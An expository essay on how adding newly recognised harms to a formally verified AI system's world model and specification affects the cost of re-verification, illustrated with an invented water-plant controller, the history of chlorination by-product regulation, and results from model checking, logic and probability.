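# The cost of re-verifying a formally verified AI system when new kinds of harm are added

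## How a verified AI system registers harm, and what adding a harm variable changes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as a written specification requires. Engineers have used it on processors, operating-system kernels and aircraft controllers, and some AI researchers want to extend it to AI systems that act in the world, so that each system comes with a proof that it avoids certain harms. Such a proof covers only the harms its authors included. People keep discovering harms after a system is in use, and each harm they add changes the mathematics underlying the proof. The re-verification cost is the work needed to restore the guarantee, which includes revising the mathematics, redoing the proofs, and getting people to review and approve the result.

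Operators can update a verified system as people learn more about its effects if the cost of re-verifying it is low. A high cost gives them a reason to leave a new harm off the list, and the proof then stays valid while covering a shrinking share of what people worry about.

### Model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals its name and its usual form, which has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states formally, in the world model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. It produces a certificate, a proof or bound that a machine can check, for that exact system, model and specification.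 The whole guarantee fits in one line:

*System S in model M satisfies specification P.*

An appendix to the paper defines each letter. S is a policy, which maps everything the system has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. M takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It can return several distributions because modellers sometimes cannot assign probabilities to what happens next. The specification assigns every pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

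In an invented example, an AI controller runs a water plant. Its world model has three variables: the level of a storage tank (20 values), the flow rate from the tank through the plant (10 values) and the chlorine dose (5 values). That gives 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 states. At each step the controller reads the state and sets the flow and the dose. The model then gives every tank level that could come next if the inflow from the river is within a stated range.

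P has two clauses. The tank must stay below level 20, where it overflows, and the dose setting must be at least half the flow setting, because chlorine has less time to kill bacteria when water flows faster. Nineteen tank levels meet the first clause and 30 of the 50 combinations of flow and dose meet the second, so 30 × 19 = 570 states are acceptable and the other 430 are not.

To certify the controller, the verifier looks for a set of acceptable states that includes the starting state. From any state in the set, the plant's next state must also be in the set, whatever the river does. Membership in the set is then an invariant, a property that holds at the start and after every step. The set serves as the certificate, and a simple program can check it state by state, however the verifier found it.

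### Harms the certificate cannot register

Now suppose the chlorine reacts with organic matter in the river water and forms toxic by-products. On two days, the tank level is 12, the flow is 6 and the dose is 4. On the first day the river is clean, and the tap water contains 0.02 milligrams of by-products per litre. On the second the river is full of rotted leaves, and the tap water contains 0.70 milligrams per litre. The model represents both days as the same state, (12, 6, 4). Because P depends only on level, flow and dose, it must have the same truth value on both days, and in this case it is true.

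The same argument applies to any harm that M has no variable for. Let h be a measure of such a harm, and take two situations that agree on every variable in M but differ in h. M represents both as the same state, and P can refer only to M's variables, so P has the same truth value in both. No value of h can therefore violate P, and a proof that S in M satisfies P gives no information about h. The certificate remains valid after h is recognized as a harm.

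The framework's completeness requirement does not close this gap. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all potential future effects *relevant to the safety specification*, and an effect that no clause mentions is not relevant in that sense. Mistakes about the listed variables are easier to allow for. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they point out, the guarantee over n steps still holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which is about 90% for ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps. No such discount can be applied to unlisted by-products, because the guarantee makes no claim about them.

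A specification could try to forbid harm in general, without listing kinds of harm. The same paper sketches a definition under which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a yes-or-no variable H for harm, whose probability depends on a theory of the world that the system learns from data. But the value of the outcome in the first definition depends on other variables in the model, and H covers only what somebody decided to count as harm. In 1970, nobody would have counted drinking a glass of chlorinated water as harm. A general harm variable probably helps with new causes of a familiar injury, but much less with an injury that nobody is looking for.

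### Who gets to add a harm

Critics of formal approaches object that the people who write specifications are seldom the people the systems harm. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot settle what safety means in a contested social setting, and that affected people need channels through which their dissent can change the specification. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) warns that evaluators will miss some harms if they overlook the communities that bear them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a taxonomy of harms built from Reddit posts, includes people's grief when a company discontinues their AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy it reviewed. The reply to this objection is that the list of harms can be revised, and that the people it left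 out can help revise it. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the risk criteria, and they see it as an advantage that outsiders can audit and dispute written specifications. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) makes a similar point about hazard analysis, where an explicit list of losses leaves omissions visible and open to challenge. Some on the formal side also support participation. Stanford HAI (2024) reports an argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang that the formal case for taking AI safety seriously is itself a case for involving more people.

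That reply depends on revision being affordable, which it largely is for an ordinary harm taxonomy. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy designed to be extensible, and *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy for India, has plans to add and retire entries with the help of user studies and WhatsApp voice notes. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) notes that organisations often find it infeasible to assemble representative groups, but once people have agreed on a new entry, adding it to a taxonomy only means editing a document. Adding it to a verified system means revisiting the proof as well, so a right to propose harms is worth little if the operator can't afford to re-verify the system.

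### The by-products of chlorine, 1974 to 1983

The toxic by-products in the invented plant are real. In *Trihalomethanes and Other By-Products Formed by Chlorination of Drinking Water*, Singer (1993) dates chlorination in the United States to 1908 and notes that it helped control typhoid fever and cholera. For more than sixty years nobody regulated its by-products, in part because nobody could measure them. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Drinking Water*, advances in analytical chemistry in the 1970s made it possible to detect organic chemicals at a few parts per billion.

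In 1974 researchers in Rotterdam and New Orleans identified trihalomethanes in chlorinated drinking water. These compounds, which include chloroform, form when chlorine reacts with natural organic matter. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed 80 cities the next year and found that they were widespread. In 1976 the National Cancer Institute linked chloroform to cancer in laboratory animals. On 29 November 1979, EPA's *National Interim Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Control of Trihalomethanes in Drinking Water* set a limit of 0.10 milligrams per litre for four trihalomethanes combined. The limit applied to water systems serving at least 75,000 people from 1981, seven years after the discovery, and to those serving 10,000 to 75,000 from 1983. A second survey, of 113 communities, had meanwhile found up to 0.78 milligrams per litre in samples left to react fully, so the invented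 plant's bad day is plausible.

EPA had to choose what to measure and where to set the limit, as would anyone adding a harm variable. A coalition of water utilities wanted a limit on chloroform alone, and no lower than 0.3 milligrams per litre. EPA instead limited the sum of chloroform and the brominated compounds, partly because a chloroform limit would have required nothing of towns with little chloroform and a lot of the brominated compounds. The sum also served as a proxy for many other by-products that chemists could not yet readily identify. EPA described its limit of 0.10 milligrams per litre as feasible and warned against reading it as absolutely safe.

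Reducing the new harm could also increase an old one, bacterial contamination. Utilities complied mostly by changing their chlorine doses, adding the chlorine later in the plant, or switching to chloramines, which Singer describes as a much weaker disinfectant. Changes like these can let bacteria through if a utility manages them badly. EPA therefore required utilities to get State approval before significantly changing their treatment to meet the limit, with extra monitoring to protect the microbiological quality of the water.

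EPA also exempted the roughly 57,000 systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, which together supplied a fifth of the population on community water systems. Most of these systems drew on groundwater with little organic matter, so the harm was likely to be smaller there, and EPA expected to include them later. But EPA also gave as a reason that it and the States could not adequately supervise treatment changes at so many plants. The difficulty of re-approving systems safely therefore helped keep a new harm unregulated in some of them, although the record does not show how much it counted relative to the other reasons.

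The list kept growing. Richardson records another rule in 1998, and *A review on the 40th anniversary of the first regulation* reports that researchers had characterised more than 600 disinfection by-products four decades after the 1979 rule.

### What the operator has to redo

Back in the invented plant, adding by-products changes both the model and the specification. The new model M′ has a fourth variable, the by-product level. With ten bands for it, the 1,000 states become 10,000. M′ will probably need further variables for causes that M could ignore, since EPA lists the season, the water's temperature and acidity and the chemistry of the raw water among the things that determine how much forms. The new specification P′ consists of P and an extra clause Q, which keeps the by-product level under a limit. The operator holds a certificate for S, M and P and now needs one for S, M′ and P′.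 That comes to two claims:

- S in M′ satisfies P, which is the old promise in the new model;
- S in M′ satisfies Q, which is the new promise.

The operator can try re-checking the old promise, which means running its existing proof, unchanged, against the new model. If the proof passes, the old promise needs no new proof. Whether it passes depends mostly on whether the added variable influences the old ones. No earlier proof covers by-products, so the new promise requires re-proving, which means searching for a new proof where the old one fails or does not cover the claim.

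The new promise may also be false. At flow 10, the disinfection clause permits only dose 5. If that dose breaks the by-product limit when the river is full of organic matter, the controller must reduce the flow on such days. The tank then drains more slowly and may overflow. The operator therefore needs a different controller, S′. The old certificate applied only to S, so every clause must be proved again, including the overflow clause, which has nothing to do with chlorine.

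Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues liken checking to confirming that something is a needle, and proving to finding the needle in a haystack. They note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. The difference in work hardly matters for a system with 10,000 states, because a computer can enumerate them all. It matters for systems too large to enumerate, such as operating-system kernels, where engineers have measured how much work it takes to extend a proof.

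Proof work is only part of the bill. The full re-verification cost has these items:

- revising the world model, including the measurements that show how the new harm arises;
- revising the specification, including the argument over where to set the limit;
- re-checking the existing proofs;
- re-proving whatever fails or was never covered;
- human review of the new model and specification;
- renewed approval, where a regulator or customer requires it.

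Faster computers and better AI help most directly with the two proof items. The chlorine case suggests that the first two items can be slow on their own. The EPA took five years to go from the discovery to a rule, and it dealt with 391 written comments and 157 witnesses on trihalomethanes alone.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that once people have satisfactory specifications and scalable methods of verification, each new AI system should be much cheaper to verify, so the initial expense spreads over many systems. This saving comes from reusing an existing specification to check new systems. Adding a harm changes the specification that an existing system must be checked against, and their argument does not extend to that case without further evidence.

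### The Safeguarded AI programme and the missing test case

The obvious source of such evidence is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields, such as energy networks and clinical trials, behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 the programme dropped an £18m machine-learning phase because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills without its help. In the following months it also cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical infrastructure, though the first-phase projects will run to completion, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

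The current plan dates from May 2026. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that Ammann wrote as the new director, moves the £18m into open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models, specifications and proofs, and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. A second reason she gives for the change is that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams on its *Safeguarded AI* page to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints. A separate red team would attack the software. The programme ends in late 2027.

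The programme's early call for theory included "version control" for models and specifications, a way to update them incrementally. The 2026 thesis calls for a proof database in which adding facts does not require re-checking everything already there. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. Part of the programme seeks ways for affected groups to deliberate over acceptable risks. These are aims, but the software now expected will carry proofs of particular security properties against stated threats, which cover far less than a general list of harms would. Water operations appear only in an appendix, among possible applications.

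Nobody has yet reported a deployed AI system with a verified general harm list, or an extension of such a list. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda that includes a similar process, in which a blocked warehouse corridor invalidates part of a delivery robot's specification and a language model rewrites it to be verified again. Evidence about cost therefore has to come from systems that share some of the steps. Engineers have added features and new properties to verified software and recorded the proof work, and regulated industries have records of what renewed approval takes. These cases provide the least evidence about how long people take to agree on what a new harm is and how much of it to accept.

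## Theorems on when earlier proofs survive an added variable

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several general results about when an old proof carries over to an enlarged model. When the conditions of these results hold, the operator only needs to prove what is required for the new harm. Whether they hold depends on what has changed in the model, and adding a harm can involve up to three changes.

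The operator of the invented water plant might enlarge only the model, by adding the water's temperature without promising anything about it. They might extend only the specification, by promising that the tank will never fall below level 3, so that the fire brigade always has water. Or they might change only the controller, by installing new software. Accounting for chlorine by-products changes both the model and the specification, and sometimes the controller too.

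Adding requirements to a specification does not invalidate old proofs, because if S in M satisfies P, it still satisfies P whatever the other requirements are. Changing the controller undermines old proofs the most, since the old certificate covers only S. However, the old proof can still cover a new controller S′ if S chooses at random among several actions. A proof that the tank never overflows must then cover every action S might pick, so it also covers S′ if S′ only picks actions that S might have picked in the same circumstances.

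Enlarging the model falls somewhere in between, and most of the theory is about this case.

### Projection onto the old variables

Call any sequence of states that can occur when S runs the plant in M a *behaviour* of S in M. The extended model M′ has behaviours too, and each of their states includes a by-product reading. To project such a behaviour onto the old variables, delete that reading from every state. The sequence (12, 6, 4, 3), (13, 6, 4, 3) becomes (12, 6, 4), (13, 6, 4). The theorem is then:

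*Suppose that every behaviour of S in M′, projected onto the old variables, is a behaviour of S in M. Then any event described in the old variables that never happens in M never happens in M′ either.*

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the event, say an overflow, happens in a behaviour of M′. Whether the tank overflows depends only on its level, so the projected behaviour, which omits the by-product readings, also contains an overflow. By assumption, the projected behaviour is a behaviour of S in M. But the old proof established that no behaviour of S in M contains an overflow, so no behaviour of M′ can contain one either.

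The argument holds regardless of how long the old proof was or how the verifier found it. Even if that proof took ten years, the only work left is to check the condition.

It is enough to check single steps, rather than whole behaviours, which can go on forever. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives a standard version of this theorem. One model *simulates* another over a shared vocabulary if three things hold: every starting state of the second has a partner in the first, partners agree on the shared vocabulary, and whenever the second model can take a step, the first can take a matching one. In the plant, the partner of each state of M′ is the same state without the by-product reading. A program can check whether M also allows every possible next step from each of the 10,000 states of M′.

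If M simulates M′ in this sense, the theorem guarantees that any property about what holds on all possible paths carries over from M to M′, such as "the tank never overflows" or "the tank always returns below level 15 within ten steps". The theorem does not cover statements that something remains possible, such as "the operator can always drain the tank", because M′ may have fewer behaviours than M. It also does not cover claims about causes. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2018) shows that adding variables can change whether one event counts as a cause of another, even when all the relations among the old variables stay the same.

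### Sound abstraction, and the room a pessimistic model leaves

Dalrymple and colleagues call essentially the same condition *sound abstraction*. They rank ways of building world models by how much safety each would provide, and they place models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics near the top. Their definition uses a detailed model, a coarse model and a rule for translating detailed states into coarse ones. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if, whenever the detailed model can step from one state to another, the coarse model can step from the translation of the first state to the translation of the second. If M′ is the detailed model and the translation deletes the by-product reading, this condition is the same as the step-by-step check.

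The definition is intended for the move from physics to a workable model, but it also has a consequence for a growing harm list. If M was a sound abstraction of the physical plant, meaning that it allowed everything the plant can do, then the modellers can always build an M′ that meets the condition. They can draft M′ from the new chemistry and remove any step whose projection M forbids. The real plant never takes those steps, so M′ still covers everything it can do. So if new measurements show the plant doing something M forbids, M was already wrong and the old certificate never applied to the real plant.

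So the more steps M allows, the more room it leaves for later additions. Suppose M lets the river add anywhere from 0 to 6 levels of water to the tank per step. To predict by-products, the modellers now add a variable for rain, since rain washes organic matter into the river. In M′ the river adds 0 to 2 levels in dry weather and 3 to 6 in wet weather. Rain influences the tank, but M already allowed every step of M′, so the proof against overflow still holds. Had the original modellers assumed at most 4 levels, wet-weather steps of 5 or 6 levels would break the condition.

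The framework paper recommends this kind of pessimism for other reasons. Under its definition, the world model should conservatively overapproximate the relevant effects where feasible, meaning it should allow at least everything that could really happen. For people, whose behaviour nobody can model precisely, the paper suggests listing a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification against each one. If a model lets customers draw water however they like, almost no later discovery about their habits will invalidate it.

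A pessimistic model makes the original proof harder. If M allows the river to fill the tank in a single step, no controller can be safe in M, even one that would work well in practice. The operator has to do the extra proof work at the first verification, before anyone knows which harms will be added, and the pessimism may be in the wrong variables.

### Probabilities and lumpability

Many certificates will bound a probability instead of ruling an event out, for example by showing that the tank overflows in a given year with probability at most 0.4%. For these to carry over to M′, M must allow each step of M′, and the steps must also have the right probabilities.

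The classical condition is *lumpability*, which applies to Markov chains, models in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates Kemeny and Snell's theorem: when detailed states are grouped into blocks, the blocks form a Markov chain if and only if, for every pair of blocks, the probability of moving from one to the other is the same from every detailed state in the starting block.

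In the plant, each old state is a block of ten detailed states, one for each band of by-products. Suppose M gives a probability of 0.3 that the tank goes from level 12 to level 13. Lumpability requires that this probability be 0.3 in all ten bands. If it is, M's probabilities are still exact, and every bound the verifier derived from them still holds. If it is 0.3 in the lower bands and 0.5 in the higher ones, M's single figure was at best an average, and the bound on overflow may be too low.

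Lumpability can fail even when the added variable has no effect on the original ones, because the condition concerns information as well as influence. Organic matter in the river does not push water into the tank, but a lot of it is a sign of rain upstream, which means that more water is coming. Once the modellers add organic matter as a variable, the chance of a rising tank differs between its values, so lumpability fails. Atay and colleagues express the requirement as *informational closure*, which means that, given the present coarse state, knowing the detailed state must add no information about the next coarse state.

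If the new variable never shifts the probability of any next-step event by more than δ, then over n steps it shifts the probability of an overflow by at most nδ. With δ at 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is 1%, more than twice the total overflow probability of 0.4% allowed in the certificate.

A second kind is *exact lumpability*. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) explains that the ordinary condition restricts the rates at which a system leaves each detailed state, while the exact condition restricts the rates at which it enters each one and makes all the states in a block equally likely. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) remarks that most known cases are of one kind or the other, and that the exact cases tend to be the surprising ones. Exact lumpability is unlikely to help much with harms, because the plant would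 have to be equally likely to be in any of the ten by-product bands, and dangerous bands are normally much rarer than safe ones.

A pessimistic model is more promising here as well. A world model may return a set of distributions, so M can allow any probability between 0.2 and 0.5 that the tank rises from level 12 to level 13. That range includes both the 0.3 on clean days and the 0.45 on dirty days. The old bound covered the worst case over the whole range, so it still holds, as long as the proof let the probability vary within the range from step to step. *Computing Inferences for Large-Scale Continuous-Time Markov Chains by Combining Lumping with Imprecision* (2018) takes a related approach to chains too large to analyse in full, grouping their states and using imprecise probabilities for the groups.

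### Conservative extensions

The projection theorem has a loophole, because a model that allows no behaviours passes the test. Such a model has nothing to project, and the tank never overflows in it. Nobody would build an empty model on purpose, but a modeller could easily add contradictory equations by mistake, such as one that sets the by-product band to 7 in a certain state and another that caps it at 5 there. M′ then has no behaviour that passes through that state, so the verifier will vacuously prove that nothing bad ever happens there.

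A *conservative extension* adds to a theory without changing which statements in the old vocabulary are theorems. *The ERA of FOLE* (2016) gives the textbook definition, which has three requirements: the new theory's language extends the old one, every old theorem is still a theorem, and every theorem of the new theory that can be stated in the old language was already a theorem. The second requirement is automatic when people only add axioms, since in ordinary logic an extra axiom never invalidates a proof. The third ensures that a conservative extension of a consistent theory is itself consistent, because contradictory axioms would prove every statement, including old-language statements that were not theorems before.

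*Description Logics with Abstraction and Refinement* (2023) gives a version of the definition in terms of models, which requires that every model of the new theory be a model of the old one, and that every model of the old theory have a counterpart among the models of the new one that agrees with it on the old vocabulary. For the plant, every behaviour of M′ should project to a behaviour of M, which protects the old proofs. Every behaviour of M should also be the projection of some behaviour of M′, which ensures that the new equations have not ruled out any behaviour that M allowed. A modeller with good evidence that M allowed too many behaviours may want to give up the second requirement, but should do so knowingly.

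Maintainers of large medical vocabularies routinely deal with this problem. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018), in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, give the example of SNOMED CT, a healthcare vocabulary with more than 300,000 concept names. Someone who adds 50 names to it wants to be sure that the existing names unrelated to them keep their meaning.

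Adding a definition of a new word in terms of old ones is always safe. If the old theory does not imply some statement in the old language, then there is a situation in which the theory is true and the statement is false. When the new word is given the meaning its definition prescribes in that situation, the old theory and the definition are both true there, and the statement is still false. So the extended theory doesn't imply the statement either.

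Some additions that look harmless can have new consequences for the old vocabulary. In another of the survey's examples, the old theory contains the facts that humans eat something, that plants grow in some area, and that vegetarian things are healthy. The addition introduces the word "food", with the facts that humans eat food and that food which is a plant is vegetarian. The extended theory implies that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. The old theory did not imply this, even though the conclusion does not contain the word "food". In a simpler logic that cannot express "only", the same addition is conservative because the new conclusion cannot be stated. An addition can therefore affect the old vocabulary in more ways when the specification language is more expressive.

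Testing arbitrary additions for conservativeness can take a lot of computation. For ALC, a standard logic for such vocabularies, Botoeva and colleagues report that the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the size of the theories. The version of the problem stated in terms of models is undecidable even in simple cases, so no program can always give the right answer. In practice, it makes more sense to allow only additions that are conservative by construction. For a harm variable, the most useful addition of this kind is a variable that records the system's behavior without affecting it.

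### Variables that observe without influencing

Engineers who verify programs often add variables only for the proof. *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) introduced a rule for these auxiliary variables in programs whose parts run at the same time. The variables typically record what the program has done so far, or which part of it is running. The rule requires that they appear only in assignments to auxiliary variables. The program may compute them from anything, but may not use them to compute an ordinary variable or to decide what to do next. If a property is proved for the program with its auxiliary variables and does not mention them, it still holds after they are deleted.

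Owicki and Gries's rule carries a proof from a program with auxiliary variables to the same program without them. *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* (2020) explains that the rule is sound because auxiliary variables cannot influence the program's other values or its branch conditions, so the rest of the program runs as it would without them. Adding a harm requires carrying a proof in the opposite direction, from the smaller program to the larger one, and the same reasoning supports this.

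Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, state a theorem that adding a history variable to a specification and then hiding it gives a specification equivalent to the original, so the addition neither adds nor removes behaviours of the old variables. TLA+ is a language for specifying systems as a starting condition plus a description of the allowed steps. To add a history variable h, one defines its starting value in terms of the old variables. For each kind of step, one then defines h's next value in terms of the old variables before and after the step, and this definition may also use h's previous value.

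The conditions are purely syntactic. They concern which variables appear in which expressions, so a simple program can check them by reading the definitions, without exploring any states. Since h may depend on its own previous value, it can keep a running total. This is useful because many harms, such as customers' cumulative intake of by-products, build up over time.

A harm variable that meets these conditions is an *observer variable*. Lamport and Merz mention that people sometimes add a history variable just to state the property they want to prove, and that nobody has to build it into the hardware or software. A harm variable often has that role.

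### By-products as an observer variable

To see what this saves, suppose the operator of the invented plant computes by-products from only the dose and the tank level. A fuller tank holds water longer, which gives the chlorine more time to react. The by-product band is the tank level times the dose setting, divided by 10, rounded down and capped at 9. By-products also depend on the river's organic matter, as the chlorine case showed, so the operator has calibrated the formula to the dirtiest water on record. The band is therefore an upper limit, and the true level is lower on most days.

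Only 1,000 of the 10,000 states in M′ can occur, because the formula fixes the band for each old state. For example, the state (12, 6, 4) always has band 4, because 12 × 4 = 48. The controller does not read the band, and the band affects neither the river nor the tank. It is therefore an observer variable, so the old proofs that the tank never overflows and that the dose is never too low for the flow remain valid. The operator needs a new certificate for M′, but a program can produce it by adding the correct band to each state in the old certificate.

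The clause Q, which limits by-products, needs one new proof. Suppose Q allows bands up to 7. Of the 570 states that P accepts, Q rejects the 40 with dose 5 and a tank level of 16 to 19 (four levels, each with ten possible flow values), which leaves 530 acceptable states. The proof must show that the plant can never enter any of those 40 states.

The old certificate, a set of acceptable states that the plant never leaves, helps here as well. If none of the 40 is in it, Q holds and the new proof is a look-up. Otherwise, the verifier removes them from the set, then removes any state from which the river could carry the plant out of the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. Each round but the last removes at least one state, so the procedure takes at most 531 rounds. If the starting state is still in the set at the end, the set is a certificate for P and Q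 together. If it has been removed, the river can push the plant over the by-product limit under this controller, so Q is false and the operator needs a different controller.

The favourable result depends on the formula's simplicity. But because the formula assumes the dirtiest water every day, it may reject a controller that would in fact stay within the limit. The operator could get a more accurate verdict by modelling organic matter explicitly. Proofs that something never happens would survive this change as long as M already allowed the inflows that come with organic matter, but the probability bounds might not. If the operator also installs a by-product sensor and lets the controller adjust the dose in response, by-products become a feedback variable, which means they influence how the old variables evolve. Observer results then no longer apply, and the old guarantees can fail.

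### The frame rule

Sometimes the new harm is unrelated to the system's work. Software verifiers handle this case with the *frame rule* of separation logic, a method for reasoning about programs that change a computer's memory. The rule is named after the frame problem in AI, the problem of describing an action's effects without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

Suppose someone has proved that a program started in a state satisfying A ends in a state satisfying B. The frame rule lets them conclude that if the program starts with both A and R true, where R is any statement about a separate part of memory, it ends with both B and R true. According to *Uniqueness is Separation* (2026), one can verify a program as if memory contained only what the program needs, then run it in a larger memory knowing that the rest neither affects the program nor changes because of it. As stated in *An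 Algebraic Glimpse at Bunched Implications and Separation Logic* (2017), the rule requires that the program not modify any variable that appears in R. *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule* (2025) proves a frame rule for programs that make random choices, with the same condition. O'Hearn (2019) credits the rule with making separation logic scale, because a proof need only deal with a program's *footprint*, the resources it accesses.

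Suppose the plant's computer begins to store a list of customers on home dialysis, whom the utility must warn before it changes disinfectant, and the new harm is corruption of that list. The control program never writes to that part of memory, so the frame rule preserves the old proofs and also establishes, without a separate proof, that the control program won't corrupt the list. An observer variable preserves the old proofs but doesn't establish the new property. The controller's doses change the by-products, so Q needs its own proof.

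The frame rule helps less with harms outside the computer. The programming language and the hardware enforce separation in memory, but modellers have to argue that two things in a river or a town are separate, and that argument may be wrong. Before 1974, for example, most people would have treated the chlorine dose and the cancer rate as separate.

### Joining proofs and sharing out a risk budget

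If the operator has proved that S in M′ satisfies P and that S in M′ satisfies Q, then S in M′ satisfies both, because each property holds for every behaviour. The two proofs need only concern the same system and the same model.

That requirement fails if the operator keeps by-products down by adding a second device with its own controller. Each controller then has its own proof, and each may disturb the assumptions of the other. Owicki and Gries give a condition for joining such proofs, called *interference freedom*: no action of one part can make false any assertion in another part's proof. In their simplest example, two parts with one action and two assertions each require four checks. A third part of the same size would bring the total to twelve. In general, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of parts, so each added device takes more work to verify than the last.

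When guarantees are probabilistic, combining proofs raises the allowed probability of failure, even if the proofs are about the same system. The reason is the *union bound*, a basic fact of probability theory: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) builds a verification method on this fact. Every statement in its logic includes a number β, the largest probability with which the promised result may fail. One rule combines two results about the same program and, as *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) describes it, adds their failure probabilities.

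Suppose the plant has a *risk budget* of 1% a year, the total permitted probability of any harm on the list. The operator has proved that overflow and insufficient disinfection each have a probability of at most 0.4%, so the total is at most 0.8%, within budget. By-products are then added to the list, and the operator proves that the plant exceeds their limit with a probability of at most 0.4%. All three proofs are correct, but their bounds now add up to 1.2%, so they no longer show that the plant stays within its risk budget.

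The claim may still be true. If each harm has a probability of exactly 0.4%, the probability of at least one of them lies between 0.4%, if they always happen together, and 1.2%, if no two ever do. If the harms are independent, the claim is false, since the probability is 1 − 0.996³, or about 1.195%. If the operator can prove that overflow and excess by-products happen together with a probability of at least 0.2%, they can subtract that from the sum and get back to 1%. This requires a new proof about the joint behaviour of the two harms, which neither of the separate proofs provides.

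A more obvious remedy is to tighten the separate bounds to a third of a percent each. That means re-proving the bounds for the two old harms, although nothing about those harms has changed. How much extra safety margin this requires depends on how quickly the risk falls as the margin grows. One example in Barthe and colleagues is an algorithm that protects private data by adding random noise to the scores of several candidates and picking the highest. The proof divides the permitted failure probability equally among the candidates, and the bound on the error grows only with the logarithm of their number. If the total permitted probability is 1%, going from two candidates to three raises the error bound by about 8%. The noise in that example has exponentially shrinking tails. Flood sizes often don't, so the same tightening could require a much larger margin, perhaps more than the existing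 controller has.

The operator could also avoid re-proving the bounds on old harms by never allocating the whole budget. If the first harm gets half of it and each later harm gets half of what remains, the total stays below 1% however long the list becomes, and no old bound needs tightening. But the second harm must stay below 0.25%, the third below 0.125%, and the tenth below about one in 100,000, so the harms people discover last get the strictest limits, whether or not they are the worst. Proofs that rule an event out completely avoid this problem because they add zero to the sum.

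## Theoretical results on how a new harm variable undoes earlier guarantees

When a new harm breaks the conditions of these theorems, an earlier result may become false in the new model, which calls for a new controller or a weaker guarantee. The result may instead lose its proof, so that nobody knows whether it still holds, and re-verification then requires more proof work. If the result stays true but covers less than people now want, only the part it leaves out needs a proof.

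### Feedback

The operator of the invented plant can add the river's organic matter to the model as a variable with four values, 0 to 3, instead of assuming the dirtiest water every day. With this variable and the ten by-product bands, M′ has 40,000 states.

Organic matter also consumes chlorine. Suppose each unit of it uses up one unit of chlorine. M uses a single variable, the dose, for both the chlorine the pump adds and the chlorine in the water, which are always equal in M because nothing there consumes chlorine. In M′, the controller can set a dose of 4 when organic matter is at 2, which leaves 2 units in the water. The disinfection clause requires 3 units at flow 6. M has no step in which a setting of 4 leaves 2 units in the water, so the projection theorem does not apply, and the claim that S in M′ satisfies P is false if S ever sets a dose of 4 at flow 6 when organic matter is at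 2.

The old model accepted 30 combinations of flow and dose whatever the river's condition. In M′, all 30 disinfect the water when organic matter is at 0, but only 20 do at 1, 12 at 2 and 6 at 3. On the dirtiest days, even the highest dose is enough only for flows up to 4. The old proof contains no mistake, but in M′ its guarantee holds only when organic matter is at 0.

The operator could keep the old clause's wording by reading "dose" as the pump setting, which organic matter does not change. The clause would then stay true in M′, but satisfying it would no longer keep bacteria out of the tap water. So whether this discovery makes the old result false or merely too narrow depends on how the modellers defined "dose".

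Researchers modeling real water networks long made a similar simplification. *Control-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Species Water Quality Dynamics in Drinking Water Networks* (2022) found virtually no control studies that allowed for other substances reacting with chlorine. *Comprehensive Framework for Controlling Nonlinear Multi-Species Water Quality Dynamics* (2023), which addresses that gap, describes earlier work that assumed chlorine decays at a constant rate. A controller verified against such a model would probably have had the same problem as the invented plant.

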